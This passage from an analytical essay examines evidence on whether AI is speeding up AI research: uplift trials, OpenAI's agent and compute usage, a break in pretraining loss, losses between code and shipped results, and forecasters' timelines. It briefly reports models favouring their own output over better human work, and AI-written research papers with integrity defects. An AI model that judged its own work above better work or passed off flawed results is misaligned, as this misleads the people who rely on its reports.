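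*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered newer models and again found that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be a serious weakness in a model that had to judge research.

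Epoch's tasks are a small sample from an organisation that studies AI but does not train leading models. They do show how work can shift from people to AI. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

### How much a better model adds

Most published figures measure the total benefit of AI tools, but calculating the loop gain requires the gain from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The engineers' own estimate was fourfold, and METR's survey of May 2026 reported 1.4 to 2 times.

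METR has since piloted a more suitable test, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the more capable Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, meaning it gives an existing model further training. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

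Under the earlier calibration, research effort must double for every 4.5 points on the Epoch index, so a 1.8-fold gain would be enough to sustain the loop only if the two models were no more than 3.8 points apart. If they were ten points apart, the loop gain would be 0.38.

Even that would probably be too high for research as a whole. A computer can score the task by timing a program, and AI does best at work that can be checked this way. The comparison also counts only human hours, leaving out the cost of running the models and the wait for larger experiments. The pilot is still valuable because it compares one model with another, and METR could repeat it with tasks that need more judgement.

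Compute use gives a second estimate. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen a hundredfold. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the size of the rise does not show how high it had become.

Data on individual researchers help fill this gap. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report, $2,400. Suppose a researcher also costs the company $2,400 per working day, or about $600,000 a year, and experiments take half the research budget. AI workers would then take a quarter of the budget, and the method based on spending shares would give a loop gain between 0.25 and 0.49.

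This estimate is rough. OpenAI's cost of running its own models is probably well below the list price, which would lower the estimate, but the median understates the average because a few people use far more than the rest. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Like the other estimates, this one places the loop below the growth threshold, but the fourfold rise within about three months suggests that any such figure will soon be out of date.

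OpenAI also found that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Even if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the research organisation would have had only about four times the labour of its staff alone. Since agents still needed frequent help, the true gain was probably much smaller.

### The break in pretraining loss

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict unseen code from the company's own codebase after pretraining. The measure is loss, and lower loss means better prediction.

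In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. At the new rate, a fall that used to take three years takes about five months. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would have predicted a slowdown.

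The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the break by speeding up research, which would have been strong evidence of a powerful loop. According to OpenAI's September report, the median researcher made only modest use of agents at the beginning of 2026, and the agents' total running time did not exceed human working time until June. The models released in February and March came from research that people had mostly done in 2025. Agents may have contributed more to the models released later in the year.

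A LessWrong user offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. Once it solved the problem, it could use the research it had accumulated and the computing power that had become available in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep section of the curve is mostly delayed catch-up, and the curve should flatten when the backlog runs out.

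Some of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the first line too flat. The tokenizer change alone could not have produced a sudden fall in 2026. OpenAI admits that its test code set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

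Loss also reflects only part of a model's capability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. If these are scores on the Epoch index, the gap corresponds to about a 30-fold increase in training compute by the earlier calibration.

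A company can therefore progress faster in pretraining without progressing faster overall, especially if it had neglected pretraining before. This may have happened at OpenAI. Its loss data break with the earlier trend, but the Epoch index and METR's capability index do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesized in early December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, which could explain the discrepancy.

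Similar curves from other companies would help distinguish these explanations. A backlog at OpenAI should not produce a break at its rivals, whereas generally more powerful AI research tools might produce one at several companies. Kaplan has now published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Loss levels are hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers and test data differ, but each company's curve can still show whether its own rate of progress has changed.

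### Other measures of acceleration

Progress in AI capabilities accelerated before 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found an acceleration in three, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed none. Epoch suggests this may be because the tasks tightly limit attempts and tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. A new training method is enough to explain this pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence that AI was speeding up research.

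A one-time improvement can look like a lasting acceleration, and it is disputed which of the two Anthropic's models show. METR charted the models' capability over time and argued that the data showed more than a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew the chart and found that it fitted a jump at the first Mythos model followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The apple-picking model predicts such a jump whenever a more capable AI arrives. The steeper trend suggests more than a one-time jump, but self-sustaining acceleration would require the trend to keep getting steeper, and the chart has too few AI models to show whether it does.

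If AI were speeding up research in general, more discoveries should also appear outside the companies. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public records and found that discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but discoveries of ways to make programs more efficient had not accelerated dramatically. Mathematics has since sped up much more. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

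Optimisation is the closest of the three to AI R&D, so its slower progress in August is evidence against a strong loop at that time. The evidence is limited because companies have good reason to keep faster training methods secret.

The most direct evidence against an acceleration comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

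The two statements are compatible. If research was getting harder, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, as happens in a loop with a gain below one. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, since Google released several between the October report and the interview. But the report is based on measurements over time, and Kavukcuoglu didn't estimate how much AI contributed. Until Google publishes such an estimate, the report should carry more weight.

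### Losses between code and results

Extra code strengthens the loop only if it leads to a better model. Evidence from ordinary software development suggests that much of the increase in coding does not result in more released software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

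A 180 per cent increase multiplies activity by 2.8, while releases grow by a factor of 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, releases grow about a quarter as much as activity, so each doubling of code raises releases by about 19 per cent. At that rate, an eightfold increase in code, like Anthropic's, would produce only 1.7 times as much finished work. This is within the range that METR's respondents reported, although the agreement may be a coincidence. The 180 per cent is the top of a range, so typical losses could be smaller, and a release can also contain more improvements than before.

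*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) found a smaller loss at an earlier stage. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that the additional code worked. But developers can meet a target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and a harmless change may still be of little use.

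Losses are greater where nobody can test the output automatically. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 scientific papers written by nine AI agents. They found integrity defects in 114, and no paper met all the criteria scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. A research loop that accepted such papers would have to spend much of its time finding and correcting errors, or build later work on false results.

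In Burtsev's model, these losses lower χ, the fraction of a potential gain that reaches a successor model. With his illustrative values of 3 for the recursive gain and 2 for frontier hardening, a χ of one quarter gives a reproduction number of 0.38. Raising χ to two thirds would bring that number to one, even if the models became no better at writing code. Large losses therefore make the loop weak today, but they also mean that automating review and testing could strengthen it quickly.

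A shortage of computing power could still cause losses after review stops doing so. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025, but its computing capacity had also grown greatly, so agents do not account for all of the increase. When OpenAI limited where its newest model, Astra, could run that month, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59 per cent within a week, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run, which suggests that producing ideas faster would not have raised the number of experiments by much.

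### How forecasters read the evidence

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from this record. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the authors at the forecasting group AI Futures Project expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The authors now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

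The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Because a speed-up need not be self-sustaining, the estimate supports a forecast of fast progress better than one of continuing acceleration. Today's agents would also need better judgement to replace the best researchers, and Epoch's tests and OpenAI's own account show that judgement is where AI is weakest. The forecasters could answer that success on longer coding tasks more than doubled in seven months, and that judgement may improve just as fast once companies work out how to train it.

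Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can verify and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. The contrast between recent results in mathematics and the failed tasks at Epoch supports their first claim. The loss between code and releases supports their claim about organisations, at least outside AI companies.

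Their argument applies less well to an AI laboratory, which can start using a new tool within days and has a strong incentive to reorganise its work around it. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Much of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is therefore about what would happen after closure. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so evidence about closure and what follows it could arrive within a few years.
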